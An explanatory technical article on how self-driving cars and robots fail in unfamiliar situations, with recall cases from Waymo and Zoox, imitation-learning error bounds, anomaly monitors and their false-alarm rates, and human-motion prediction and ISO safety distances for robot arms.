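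Like the officer, the other vehicle was out of sight behind an obstacle. An intersection that looks clear may have hidden areas from which a vehicle can emerge. At a normal green light, a car can usually rely on the signals to hold back cross-traffic, but not when an officer has taken over. The lost order and the hidden vehicle therefore made each other more dangerous.

Waymo's cars made a similar mistake with school buses, stopping for them and then moving off while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out, as described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety.)

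The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished the update for hand-directed traffic on 6 November. Police also direct traffic with their cars, as they did in the traffic break on Interstate 280. According to Rivers, the taxi briefly drove onto the shoulder there before the police blocked that too. Software that has learned to obey an officer's hand at an intersection may not obey a patrol car weaving on a freeway, though both can mean "stay there".

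### Detecting the hazard and driving on

A car can also detect a hazard but respond inadequately. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but kept driving. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect affected higher-speed roads, where its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

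Waymo left blank the field for the cause of the defect. One possible cause is that the planner made a bad trade-off. Planners commonly assign a penalty to each possible action and choose the action with the lowest expected penalty. In the invented example below, slowing down is ideal in shallow water but nearly useless in deep water.

| Action | Cost in shallow water | Cost in deep water |
|---|---|---|
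| Continue at normal speed | 2 | 100 |
| Slow down | 1 | 90 |
| Stop | 5 | 5 |

If p is the probability that the water is deep, the expected cost of slowing down is 1 + 89p, while stopping always costs 5. Slowing down therefore has the lower expected cost whenever p is below about 4.5%. If the software estimates p at 3% when it is really 50%, it will slow down and drive in. It has detected the water and may have measured its edges correctly, but its estimate of p is wrong. That estimate is hard to get right for floods because a camera captures the surface and not the depth. An error in the costs could have the same effect. Stopping is also risky, since a stationary car on a fast road can be hit from behind, and this may be why the defect affected only higher-speed roads.

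Another possibility is that the system averaged different human decisions. Suppose that half the human drivers in the training data stop at a certain kind of flooded dip and the other half continue at 40 miles per hour. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict 20 miles per hour, which none of the drivers chose, and an observer could mistake that average for caution. Developers have long known about this problem, and many networks now output several possible paths with a probability for each, so it is only a guess that anything like it happened in San Antonio.

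Engineers need to know whether a system failed to recognise a hazard or failed to respond to it, because the fixes differ. Training on more pictures of floods will improve recognition, but it won't help if the planner already receives the right label and gives it too little weight. As an immediate measure, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood while its engineers worked on a remedy. This didn't require knowing which failure had occurred.

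Outside investigators often can't tell which stage failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo itself attributed an earlier recall over construction zones to cars wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. In a 2023 crash in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi detected a collision and stopped, then pulled over with the injured woman still underneath it.

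### Small errors that compound

A system can also create an unfamiliar situation itself, through a series of small errors. The risk is greater for a *policy* (a rule that maps situations to actions) learned by imitating an expert.

Human drivers usually keep near the middle of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car that is half a metre too far left and pointing at the kerb. A policy trained to imitate them will eventually steer slightly wrong and put the car in a position that the recordings rarely show. The policy is more likely to make another error there, which can take the car even further from the positions in the recordings.

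Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and let each step have a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average probability per step that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

*expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε*

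Over T decisions, the chance that the policy makes at least one error is at most Tε. The theory assumes the worst case after an error, in which the policy never returns to familiar situations and incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, adding at most T. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds (T = 100). If it errs on one decision in a thousand, the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100. If it recovered immediately from every error, the extra cost would be about 0.1. Over 100 seconds the bound is 1,000, which is also the highest possible cost, so it no longer guarantees anything.

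The T² is an upper limit for a policy that can't recover, and most driving errors are easy to recover from, so it doesn't mean that real cars crash after 100 seconds. If the car gets back to normal within k steps, the extra error is closer to kTε. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra also showed that, for deterministic policies that don't change over time, imitation with a suitable training objective can reduce the growth from quadratic to linear.

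For unfamiliar events, the more important assumption is that the error rate ε applies to the situations in which the car will start. A grass fire or a traffic break violates this assumption before the car has made any error. The policy may then err on one decision in five instead of one in a thousand, and the bound calculated from ordinary driving is no longer useful for predicting what follows.

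In Waymo's 2018 paper *ChauffeurNet*, Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a driving network on 30 million examples of human driving and found that imitation alone was not enough for complex situations. They improved the network by altering the recordings so that the car started from a bad position, and by penalising collisions and leaving the road. The altered recordings give the network practice in recovering, but only from the kinds of trouble that engineers think to create.

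People nearby can speed up the drift by reacting to what the system does. On Interstate 280, the taxi's own move left it with a cruiser cutting across its path, which is probably much rarer in recorded driving than a cruiser going straight ahead. Software agents can also drift. If an agent misreads an instruction and moves some files, its next step starts from a folder layout its user never had, and it also reads its own mistaken notes. Training an agent on the results of its own actions helps because it practises in situations it has caused.

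### Whether reasoning in words helps

A *vision-language model* takes in images and text and produces text. Developers of driverless cars increasingly use these models because they are trained on far more than driving data. The models seem well suited to avoiding several of the failures above. A model that can describe "a horse without a rider" doesn't have to classify the horse as a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. It can also keep a written note that an officer has ordered the car to stop, and it may have learned from its training text that floods are often deeper than they look.

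Developers' own tests support some of this. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a model to write out its reasoning about a scene and then produce a path for the car. On difficult cases, its planned paths were up to 12% more accurate than those of a comparable model that produced only a path, and it had fewer close encounters in simulation. In road tests, it took 99 milliseconds per decision. That speed matters because the car in the earlier freeway example had about 2.7 seconds to notice workers and decide to brake, and spending two of them writing a description would leave very little margin. A 12% gain is useful, but it would leave most errors on difficult cases in place.

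Independent tests are less encouraging about whether a model's words reflect what is in front of the car. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions with clear images, corrupted images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers even when the picture was badly degraded or missing, apparently by relying on general knowledge and hints in the question. Such guesses are often correct in ordinary traffic because most intersections are alike, but in an unusual scene the model would describe what is normally there and miss the detail that matters.

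A fluent explanation can then hide the problem. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models small enough to run on local hardware, cites research in which vision-language models claimed almost 100% confidence in objects they had made up. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on human feedback, a standard step in making a model helpful, consistently worsens calibration. So a written explanation can carry the same false confidence as a softmax score. Much of this research used small or old models, and the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but a car can't always wait for a large model to answer.

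*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language component that Waymo trained, with the help of Google's Gemini model, for rare and complex scenes. In its example, a burning vehicle leaves enough room to pass, but the component could prompt the car to take another route. The following year, Waymo's cars still drove into a flood in San Antonio and into closed freeway lanes. These incidents are hard to interpret because the company has not disclosed whether the component was active in those cars or how it described the scenes. Even a correct description of the flood would have stopped the car only if the planner gave it enough weight.

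## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

A system that mishandles an unfamiliar event can still avoid harm if another part of it detects that something is wrong. A *runtime monitor* is a component that does this while the machine is working. At each moment t, it turns what the sensors have recorded so far, and often what the machine has done, into a score u_t that should rise as the situation departs from normal. The monitor raises an alarm at the time

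*T = the first t at which u_t > δ*

where δ is a threshold that engineers choose. If the score never passes δ, there is no alarm. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, lists two aims for such a score: few alarms in runs that would have succeeded, and early alarms in runs that fail. These aims conflict, because a lower δ brings alarms forward in both kinds of run. The average of T over failed runs, a common measure of delay, also leaves out failures that raised no alarm, so a monitor that misses the difficult ones can look fast.

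### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

The cheapest score reuses the probabilities p_1 to p_K that a classifier has already computed for its K labels:

*u = 1 − the largest p_k*

For the loose horse discussed earlier, label scores of 2, 1 and 0 give u = 0.33, but scores of 10, 5 and 0 give u = 0.01. Because the monitor relies on the classifier's probabilities, it can miss an unfamiliar input when the classifier is overconfident. Engineers can adjust the probabilities after training, or train the network to give low probabilities for unusual inputs (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, 2021). But that training needs examples of unusual inputs, and future ones may not resemble them.

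Before a network picks a label, it converts the image into a list of numbers called *features*. A monitor can measure how far the features z of a new image lie from those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest label's average μ_k:

*u = the smallest, over all k, of √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k))*

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that differs from the average by 5 in only the first feature has a distance of 5, while one that differs by 5 in only the second has a distance of 0.5. The weakness is that the network learned its features to separate its own labels. If it only had to tell vehicles from people, it may not have a feature that distinguishes a patrol car with flashing lights from any other car.

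An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learned the same task from different random starting points. If p_m is the list of probabilities from network m, and p̄ is the average over all M networks, their disagreement is

*u = (1/M) × the sum over m of ‖p_m − p̄‖²*

If one network gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.98 and another gives "cyclist" 0.98, with the rest split evenly among the other classes, the disagreement measure u is 0.47, even though each network is confident. If both give "vehicle" 0.98, u is zero. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and running M networks takes about M times as much computing as running one.

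An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image x and then rebuilds it as x′. If it was trained only on images of ordinary roads, it should rebuild unusual scenes badly, so the reconstruction error ‖x − x′‖² can serve as a score for how unfamiliar an image is. But a plain grey image may be easy to rebuild even when the scene it shows is unusual.

A monitor can also predict the next video frame from earlier ones and measure the error ‖x̂_t − x_t‖² between the predicted frame x̂_t and the real frame x_t. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) arranged corner cases in a hierarchy. They found reconstruction methods in use at every level, but prediction methods mostly at the scenario level, for events that unfold over time.

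### An unpredicted object in a relevant place

Prediction error alone would trigger alarms for many harmless things, such as an aircraft entering the camera's view. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant place that an automated driving system cannot predict. The paper's monitor turns each part of this definition into a calculation.

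One network predicts the current frame, and the monitor subtracts the real frame to get an error e for each pixel. Another network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes. The monitor keeps the errors of eight classes that can move, such as people, cars and bicycles, and sets all other errors to zero. It then weights each squared error by the pixel's height h in an image of H rows, counted from zero at the bottom:

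*E_t = the sum over pixels of e² × (1 − h/(H − 1))*

If the prediction is off by 20 grey levels at a pixel on a pedestrian, a fifth of the way up the image, that pixel adds 20² × 0.8 = 320. The same error would add 80 if the pixel were four-fifths of the way up, and nothing if it were on a building. Height in the image is a rough substitute for distance, and Bolte and colleagues note that a real system would typically use lidar to estimate the time to collision. Finally, the monitor rescales E_t to a number between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in a reference period, and compares the result with the threshold.

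On a demonstration video from Stuttgart, the highest score came when a woman suddenly crossed the road on a bend. The result is sensible, but Bolte and colleagues had no labelled corner cases, so they could not measure detection or false-alarm rates.

If E_t is rescaled using its range over the drive so far, one extreme moment can prevent later ones from triggering an alarm. Suppose the lowest E_t is near zero, the threshold is 0.5, and one moment reaches 1,000. A later moment at 400 is rescaled to about 0.4 and does not trigger an alarm, although it would have if it had come first. Bolte and colleagues also allow the range to be taken from a fixed set of videos, which avoids this problem.

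The choice of classes is more limiting. A patrol car weaving across a freeway would probably score high, because cars are on the list and the movement is hard to predict. Smoke, floodwater and fallen trees are not on the list, so the monitor discards the prediction errors they cause. Bolte and colleagues also assume that a driving system will handle anything it can predict. Standing water is easy to predict from one frame to the next, yet a Waymo in San Antonio detected a flood and drove into it.

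### When every object is familiar

A truck and a set of traffic lights are both ordinary objects, but a truck carrying traffic lights can confuse a car's software. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define a *semantic anomaly* as a scene in which familiar objects stand in an unexpected relation. If R(o_i, o_j) is the relation between two objects, and C is the set of relations that belong in normal traffic, a scene is anomalous when

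*R(o_i, o_j) is not in C for at least one pair of objects*

For the truck, the relation is "carried on". The other real examples include a stop sign on a billboard, a full moon that resembles a traffic light, and police cars crossing a road diagonally, which is close to what happened on Interstate 280. Such scenes contain little that a score based on strange pixels or unknown objects would detect.

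Nobody can write out C in full, so researchers use a vision-language model in its place. The simplest monitor shows the model an image and asks whether the scene is anomalous. Brusnicki and colleagues tested this with more than 30 general models, which detected between 16% and 82% of anomalies and took about 3 to 29 seconds to answer. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Asking for a structured description first improved detection. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, went from 62% to 90% when it first described the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather. This took five queries per image, so the researchers used the procedure to label images and then trained a small model to answer in one step.

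Even a perfect detector of odd scenes would not show whether the car is doing the right thing. A stop sign on a billboard and a charged fire hose across the lane are both odd, but the car should drive past the sign and stop for the hose. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's action. A vision-language model receives 2.5 seconds of video, with the outcome hidden, and selects whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares that answer with what the car did.

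### What recent monitors detect

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a small vision-language model can answer quickly enough to run in a car. It uses clips from practice material for the hazard perception test that learner drivers take in the UK.

Other researchers have built monitors for *robot policies*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A policy can fail when its instruction is slightly reworded. In *OGAM* (2026), four policies completed all ten tasks with the original instructions, but rewording cut their success rates to between 48% and 92%. The monitor in that study tracks which objects the policy attends to. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that uses patterns of activity inside the policy's network.

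| Monitor | Test material | Detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | 1,020 real road images | 91% | About 3% | 0.08 s to compute |
| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard perception clips | 77% | 47% | 0.49 s to compute |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 235 AI-generated clips | 77% | 12% | 47 s to compute (median, similar run) |
| *OGAM* | Robot tasks, reworded instructions | 87–100% | 3–5% | 5–12 s into the task (medians) |
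| *Sparse Internal Features*, one comparison | Simulated robot tasks | 99% | 3% | 10 steps after the failure began (median) |

The robot monitors look better than most of the driving monitors, but they watch for failures at a narrow set of tasks. The best driving result is less impressive than it looks, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. (Its false-alarm rate is a calculation from the published accuracy and detection rate.)

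Overall accuracy can be misleading. Runwal and colleagues also tried a more compressed version of their model, which detected only 7 of 66 hazards, compared with 51 for the original. Yet its accuracy was higher, at 69% compared with 60%, because most of the video was normal and the more compressed version rarely raised an alarm.

Adejumo and colleagues report an average that hides a similar problem. In a slightly different run, their monitor detected 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard. Failing to react is more likely to put a car into a fire scene.

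### Why most alarms are false

About half the scenes in many of these tests are anomalous, whereas novel scenes are rare in ordinary driving. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel scenes and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. Over a million scenes, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 novel scenes | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 familiar scenes | 49,995 | 949,905 |

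Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. In general, if p is the share of scenes that are novel, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

*share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))*

In a test by Brusnicki and colleagues with equal numbers of normal and anomalous scenes, 97% of alarms were correct. If only one scene in 10,000 were anomalous, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 0.3% of alarms would be correct.

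If a car assesses a new scene every ten seconds, the 5% detector will raise 18 false alarms an hour, while the car will encounter a novel scene about once every 28 hours. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless and sometimes dangerous. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites TechCrunch's finding that sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there, was the most common cause of injury among people testing automated cars.

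If a thousand such cars called a person at every alarm, they would make 18,000 requests an hour. At one minute each, these requests would occupy 300 people full-time, and the cars could have handled almost all of the scenes themselves. Someone who has dismissed 500 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the cost of responding. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the break-even rate for simulated robot arms that stop and start again at each alarm. If S is the average saving from a detected failure and L the average loss from a false alarm, the monitor pays for itself only if

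*f < p / (1 − p) × d × S / L*

In one test, the robot's policy failed in 13.7% of runs, and the monitor detected 88% of those failures. Stopping a failing run early saved the equivalent of only about 0.09 resets, because the alarm usually came late, while each false alarm wasted about 1.24. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would break even at only 2.0–3.3% in the two main tests.

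A crash does far more harm than a failed robot task. In the driving example, the 5% detector is worth using if S is more than about 526 times L. S is an average over all detected novel events, most of which would have ended harmlessly. The case for stopping every time is therefore much weaker than a single fatal crash would suggest, even though preventing a death is surely worth more than 526 needless stops.

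A gentler response lowers L. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that having the robot release its grip and back off, instead of starting again, cut the extra penalty from the monitors by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, none of the monitors was clearly better than using no monitor in the main tests. A car could likewise slow slightly at a weak alarm and brake hard only at a strong one.

Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several detections in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.0125% and detections from 95% to 86%, and about 40% of alarms would then be real. But a plastic bag that triggers a false alarm once will probably trigger another half a second later. At Runwal and colleagues' checking speed, three checks would also take about 1.5 of the 2.7 seconds available in the earlier freeway example.

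A monitor's false-alarm rate in use may differ from the rate its threshold was set to give. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of runs, but on new runs one type of monitor gave about 7% and another averaged 26.5%. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing thresholds, can guarantee a false-alarm rate only while new data resemble the data used to set the threshold.

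### No detector for every novelty

Whatever score it uses, a detector raises an alarm only for some set of inputs, so it will always miss a novel event that produces only inputs outside that set. Engineers can enlarge the set, but that adds false alarms, and only a detector that raises an alarm for every input has no gaps. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that, without assumptions about which novelties will occur, no method can guarantee better results than random alarms. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues showed that reliable detection cannot be learned in some settings, including ones where familiar and novel inputs overlap (as when traffic hides an officer at an intersection), and identified conditions under which it can.

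These theorems describe the worst case, and novel events that arise naturally are not chosen to defeat a detector. Still, experiments show a milder form of the problem. Adejumo and colleagues trained their vision-language model on examples, and it reached 94% accuracy on new clips of the kinds of scenario it had seen in training, but only about 73% on kinds it had not.

One reply is that a monitor only needs to predict whether the machine will fail at its task, not detect novelty. Many novelties are harmless, like the missile with an extra kilometre of range, and a machine can also fail in an ordinary scene. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that takes this approach. It measures whether a robot's planned actions change erratically from one moment to the next, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making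 progress.

Failures are a better target for a monitor than unfamiliar events, because many kinds of event can lead to the same few kinds of failure. But the monitor still depends on assumptions about what failure looks like. The Sentinel study acknowledges that its two categories may not cover every failure, and that combining detectors may increase false alarms.

Failure may also look easier to predict in robot experiments than it is on a road. All 262 failures in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data were robots running out of time, so by the end, a score that only counted steps could perfectly separate failed runs from successful ones. Counting steps would not predict that a car is about to drive into a flood, because the car makes normal progress until it reaches the water.

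The alarm also has to come early enough for a response to help. In one of the main robot tests, only 34 of 66 failed runs had a point from which continuing or backing off was likely to succeed. In half of those 34 runs, the last such point came by step 64 of 220, but the monitor in the cost example raised its alarms at step 133 on average. On a road, a monitor would need to judge the car's planned path before the car follows it. Adejumo and colleagues have not yet tested their monitor this way.

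### The Zoox smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, encountered heavy smoke in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had blocked off with cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed, and first responders then put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries. It filed a recall covering 105 vehicles on 8 July and released new software a week later.

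Zoox left the cause and warning fields blank, and the filing does not mention a monitor. A score may have risen without reaching its threshold, or it may not have risen at all. Either way, no alarm came early enough to keep the car out of the smoke. The hard braking suggests the software eventually reacted to something, perhaps an object that became visible inside the smoke.

The filing says the update improves an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so smoke was probably not entirely new to the software. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records.

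Some of the general scores might also have failed to flag the smoke. Bolte and colleagues' monitor would discard the prediction errors caused by the smoke, because smoke is not one of the eight moving classes, and an autoencoder might reconstruct a grey cloud quite well. A vision-language model would probably recognise smoke, if it ran fast enough. A simpler check is to compare the sensors' current range with the distance the car needs to stop. If the range is shorter, the car is going too fast, whether the cause is smoke, fog or dust. This check would also slow the car briefly for harmless steam from a manhole, but that is a minor drawback.

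## When people behave in ways a robot does not expect

A robot that works near people needs to predict where they will be over the next few seconds, because they keep moving while it brakes. Smoke stays roughly where it is, so a machine can cope with it if it can stop within its sensors' range. But if a person walks at 1.4 metres per second toward a robot approaching at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks by 24 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

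Many forecasts of human movement assume that people head for a goal fairly directly. This works for someone carrying a box to a shelf, but it fails in some ordinary situations. If she remembers something and turns back, she may walk into the path of a robot that had planned to pass behind her. If she trips, her head and shoulders drop into space that the forecast treated as empty. A worker who sees a part slip may reach into the machine's path, and an arm can move faster than a walking body. People also react to the robot itself, and someone who steps aside for it may step into the path it has just chosen to avoid her.

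### Lowering confidence when the forecast fails

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed that a robot should measure how well its forecast is doing and keep further away when it is doing badly. Their model gives each action u that a person could take from position x the probability

*P(u | x) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / (the sum over all actions u′ of e^(βQ(x, u′)))*

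This is the softmax formula again, with β scaling the scores. Q measures how well an action serves the person's assumed goal, so for someone walking to a door, it is highest for steps along the shortest route. Every action is equally likely when β is zero, and the probability concentrates on the best action as β grows.

Researchers traditionally call β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, which makes more sense here. Someone who walks around a puddle that the robot has not detected is behaving rationally, but the model predicts her path badly.

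After each observed action, the robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule:

*new belief in β ∝ P(observed action | β) × old belief in β*

Suppose a person can either continue to the door (Q = 1) or turn away (Q = 0), and β is equally likely at first to be 3 or 0. The probability that she turns away is 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047, if β is 3, and 0.5 if β is 0. Seeing her turn away is therefore strong evidence that β is 0.

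| Steps away from the door so far | Probability that β = 3 | Forecast chance that her next step is toward the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 50% |

The robot then extends the forecast to get the probability that she will be in each place at each future moment. It rejects any path on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment. When β falls, the forecast spreads out to either side of her expected route, and the robot usually has to leave her more room. It also allows for the largest possible difference between its planned and actual paths.

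### Tests with walking people

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same space. They compared the updated β with a β fixed at 0.05 (almost no confidence) or at 10 (very high confidence).

When people walked straight to a goal that the drone's model included, all three versions did about equally well. In the second set of walks, people went around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that updated β kept further from them than the other two did and reached its destination sooner. In the third set, people walked to two known goals and then to one that the model did not include. The three drones kept similar distances from people, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

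So the method did not improve safety simply by delaying the drone, which is encouraging. But recorded people cannot react to a drone, and the method assumes that people will not react. The drone flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second, about a quarter of walking speed, and nobody fell or ran.

Later work tried to make forecasts faster and to handle more people. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) gave each person a separate β, so that one erratic walker did not make the forecasts for everyone else less certain. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that such demonstrations still involved slow robots and at most two people, because the calculation considered every place a person might be. Their method instead follows 8,192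 random samples of a person's possible future on a graphics processor, which produces about 125 forecasts a second for one person.

Lu and colleagues then tested their wheeled robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. In one test, it moved at an average of 0.7 metres per second. The robot had some near-misses, which the researchers blame on tracking errors and on people who did not behave as assumed in the model.

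### Slow updates, missing goals and too much caution

The worked example above started from an even belief, so the robot updated faster than it often would. If the person has already taken 30 steps toward the door, simple Bayesian updating makes the robot so sure of β = 3 that she must take nine steps in the other direction before the probability falls below one half. At ten observations a second, she could walk about 1.3 metres in that time. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the belief drift back toward even between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. Faster computing helps only up to a point, because the robot's sensors limit how often it gets new observations. The camera in Lu and colleagues' tests located people 30 times a second, however often the robot recalculated its forecast.

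A second problem is that even when the robot has low confidence in its model, its forecast can still miss things a person might do. At β = 0, the model treats each step as random. Someone who takes a half-metre step in a random direction every half second will typically be about 1.4 metres from her starting point after four seconds, while someone walking at the same pace straight to a goal that isn't on the robot's list will be 4 metres away. Replanning as the second person walks limits the effect of this error, but the robot's forecast keeps underestimating how far she will get.

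A very diffuse forecast can even make the robot less careful. In Fisac and colleagues' tests, the drone flew in a space 3.66 metres square, and a collision meant entering a 0.3-metre square centred on the person. If the forecast were spread evenly over the whole space, the chance of a collision at any one point would be about 0.7%, before allowing for errors in the drone's own path. That is below the 1% limit, so the drone could fly anywhere. This may partly explain why the drone with β fixed at 0.05 passed closer to people than the one that updated β.

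With several people in the room, Lu and colleagues had the opposite problem. The forecasts filled most of the free space, so the robot became too cautious. They fixed this by having the forecast treat fast movement as almost impossible for anyone standing still. The robot could then get through, but the forecast nearly ruled out surprises such as a bystander suddenly lunging for a falling cup. They also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, which the model still does not represent.

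Engineers can avoid relying on a forecast by assuming the worst about people. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, note that this often makes robots overly conservative even when everyone behaves normally. They consider it an open problem to guarantee safety with a model of people that also adapts to context.

### Keeping a distance without a forecast

In November 2023, a robot arm killed a man in his forties at a pepper-sorting plant in South Korea. BBC News, citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that he worked for a robotics company and was checking the arm's sensor. The arm apparently misidentified him as a box, gripped him and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. If that account is right, the machine had not identified him as a person, so a better forecast of human movement would not have saved him.

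A simpler safeguard stops the robot when anything comes too close. It works only when switched on, and people who inspect or repair robots sometimes have to work inside the protected area. The early reports did not establish whether such a safeguard was active.

Factories call one version of this *speed and separation monitoring*. A laser scanner or similar sensor measures how far away the nearest person is, and the robot slows down and then stops as that distance shrinks. The current rules are in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that this edition took over the distance formulas from an earlier technical specification and made them binding. As *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) sets it out, the required distance is

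*S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r*

The example below is for an arm moving toward a person at 1 metre per second. The other values come from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026): a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and a single allowance of 0.25 metres for the last three terms. The arm needs 0.4 seconds to brake.

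| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m |
| S_r | Robot's movement during its reaction time | 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 m |
| S_s | Robot's movement while braking | 1² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before detection | 0.25 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
| Z_d, Z_r | Uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot | Included above |
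| S_p | Total | 1.48 m |

This calculation does not depend on why the person is approaching. She may be turning back, fetching a tool or chasing a dropped bolt. But it does assume a maximum speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.65 metres before the arm stopped, and would reach it while it was still moving. A person who falls can also move faster than walking speed.

Slow or irregular software increases the distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the calculation has to use worst-case processing times. If a neural network normally locates people within the 0.15 seconds but occasionally takes 0.25 seconds longer, the arm in the example needs another 0.65 metres at all times.

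### What the distance costs in speed

Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives a limit for each distance d:

*v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h*

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking, T is its reaction time, and C now stands for the whole 0.25-metre allowance. At 0.94 metres, the arm may approach the person at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.49 metres it must have stopped. People normally work together at these distances.

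In a simulation by Parma and colleagues, a robot arm repeatedly moved objects for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements had been recorded. With standard monitoring, the arm averaged 15% of its programmed speed and completed 41 laps. Their controller uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm during an emergency stop, and it can also move the arm slightly off its path. With this controller, the arm averaged 81% of its programmed speed and completed 789 laps, but it reached only 93% of the programmed points, compared with all of them under standard monitoring.

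The developers of the faster controller made the comparison, so the size of the difference deserves some caution. The bigger concern is that this controller again depends on a prediction. In a test with a real arm and a live person, the person sometimes moved too quickly for the controller, and the arm briefly kept approaching after the distance between them had fallen below the permitted minimum. Parma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a larger allowance, which would reduce some of the speed advantage. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only if the person's movement stays within the model's assumptions.

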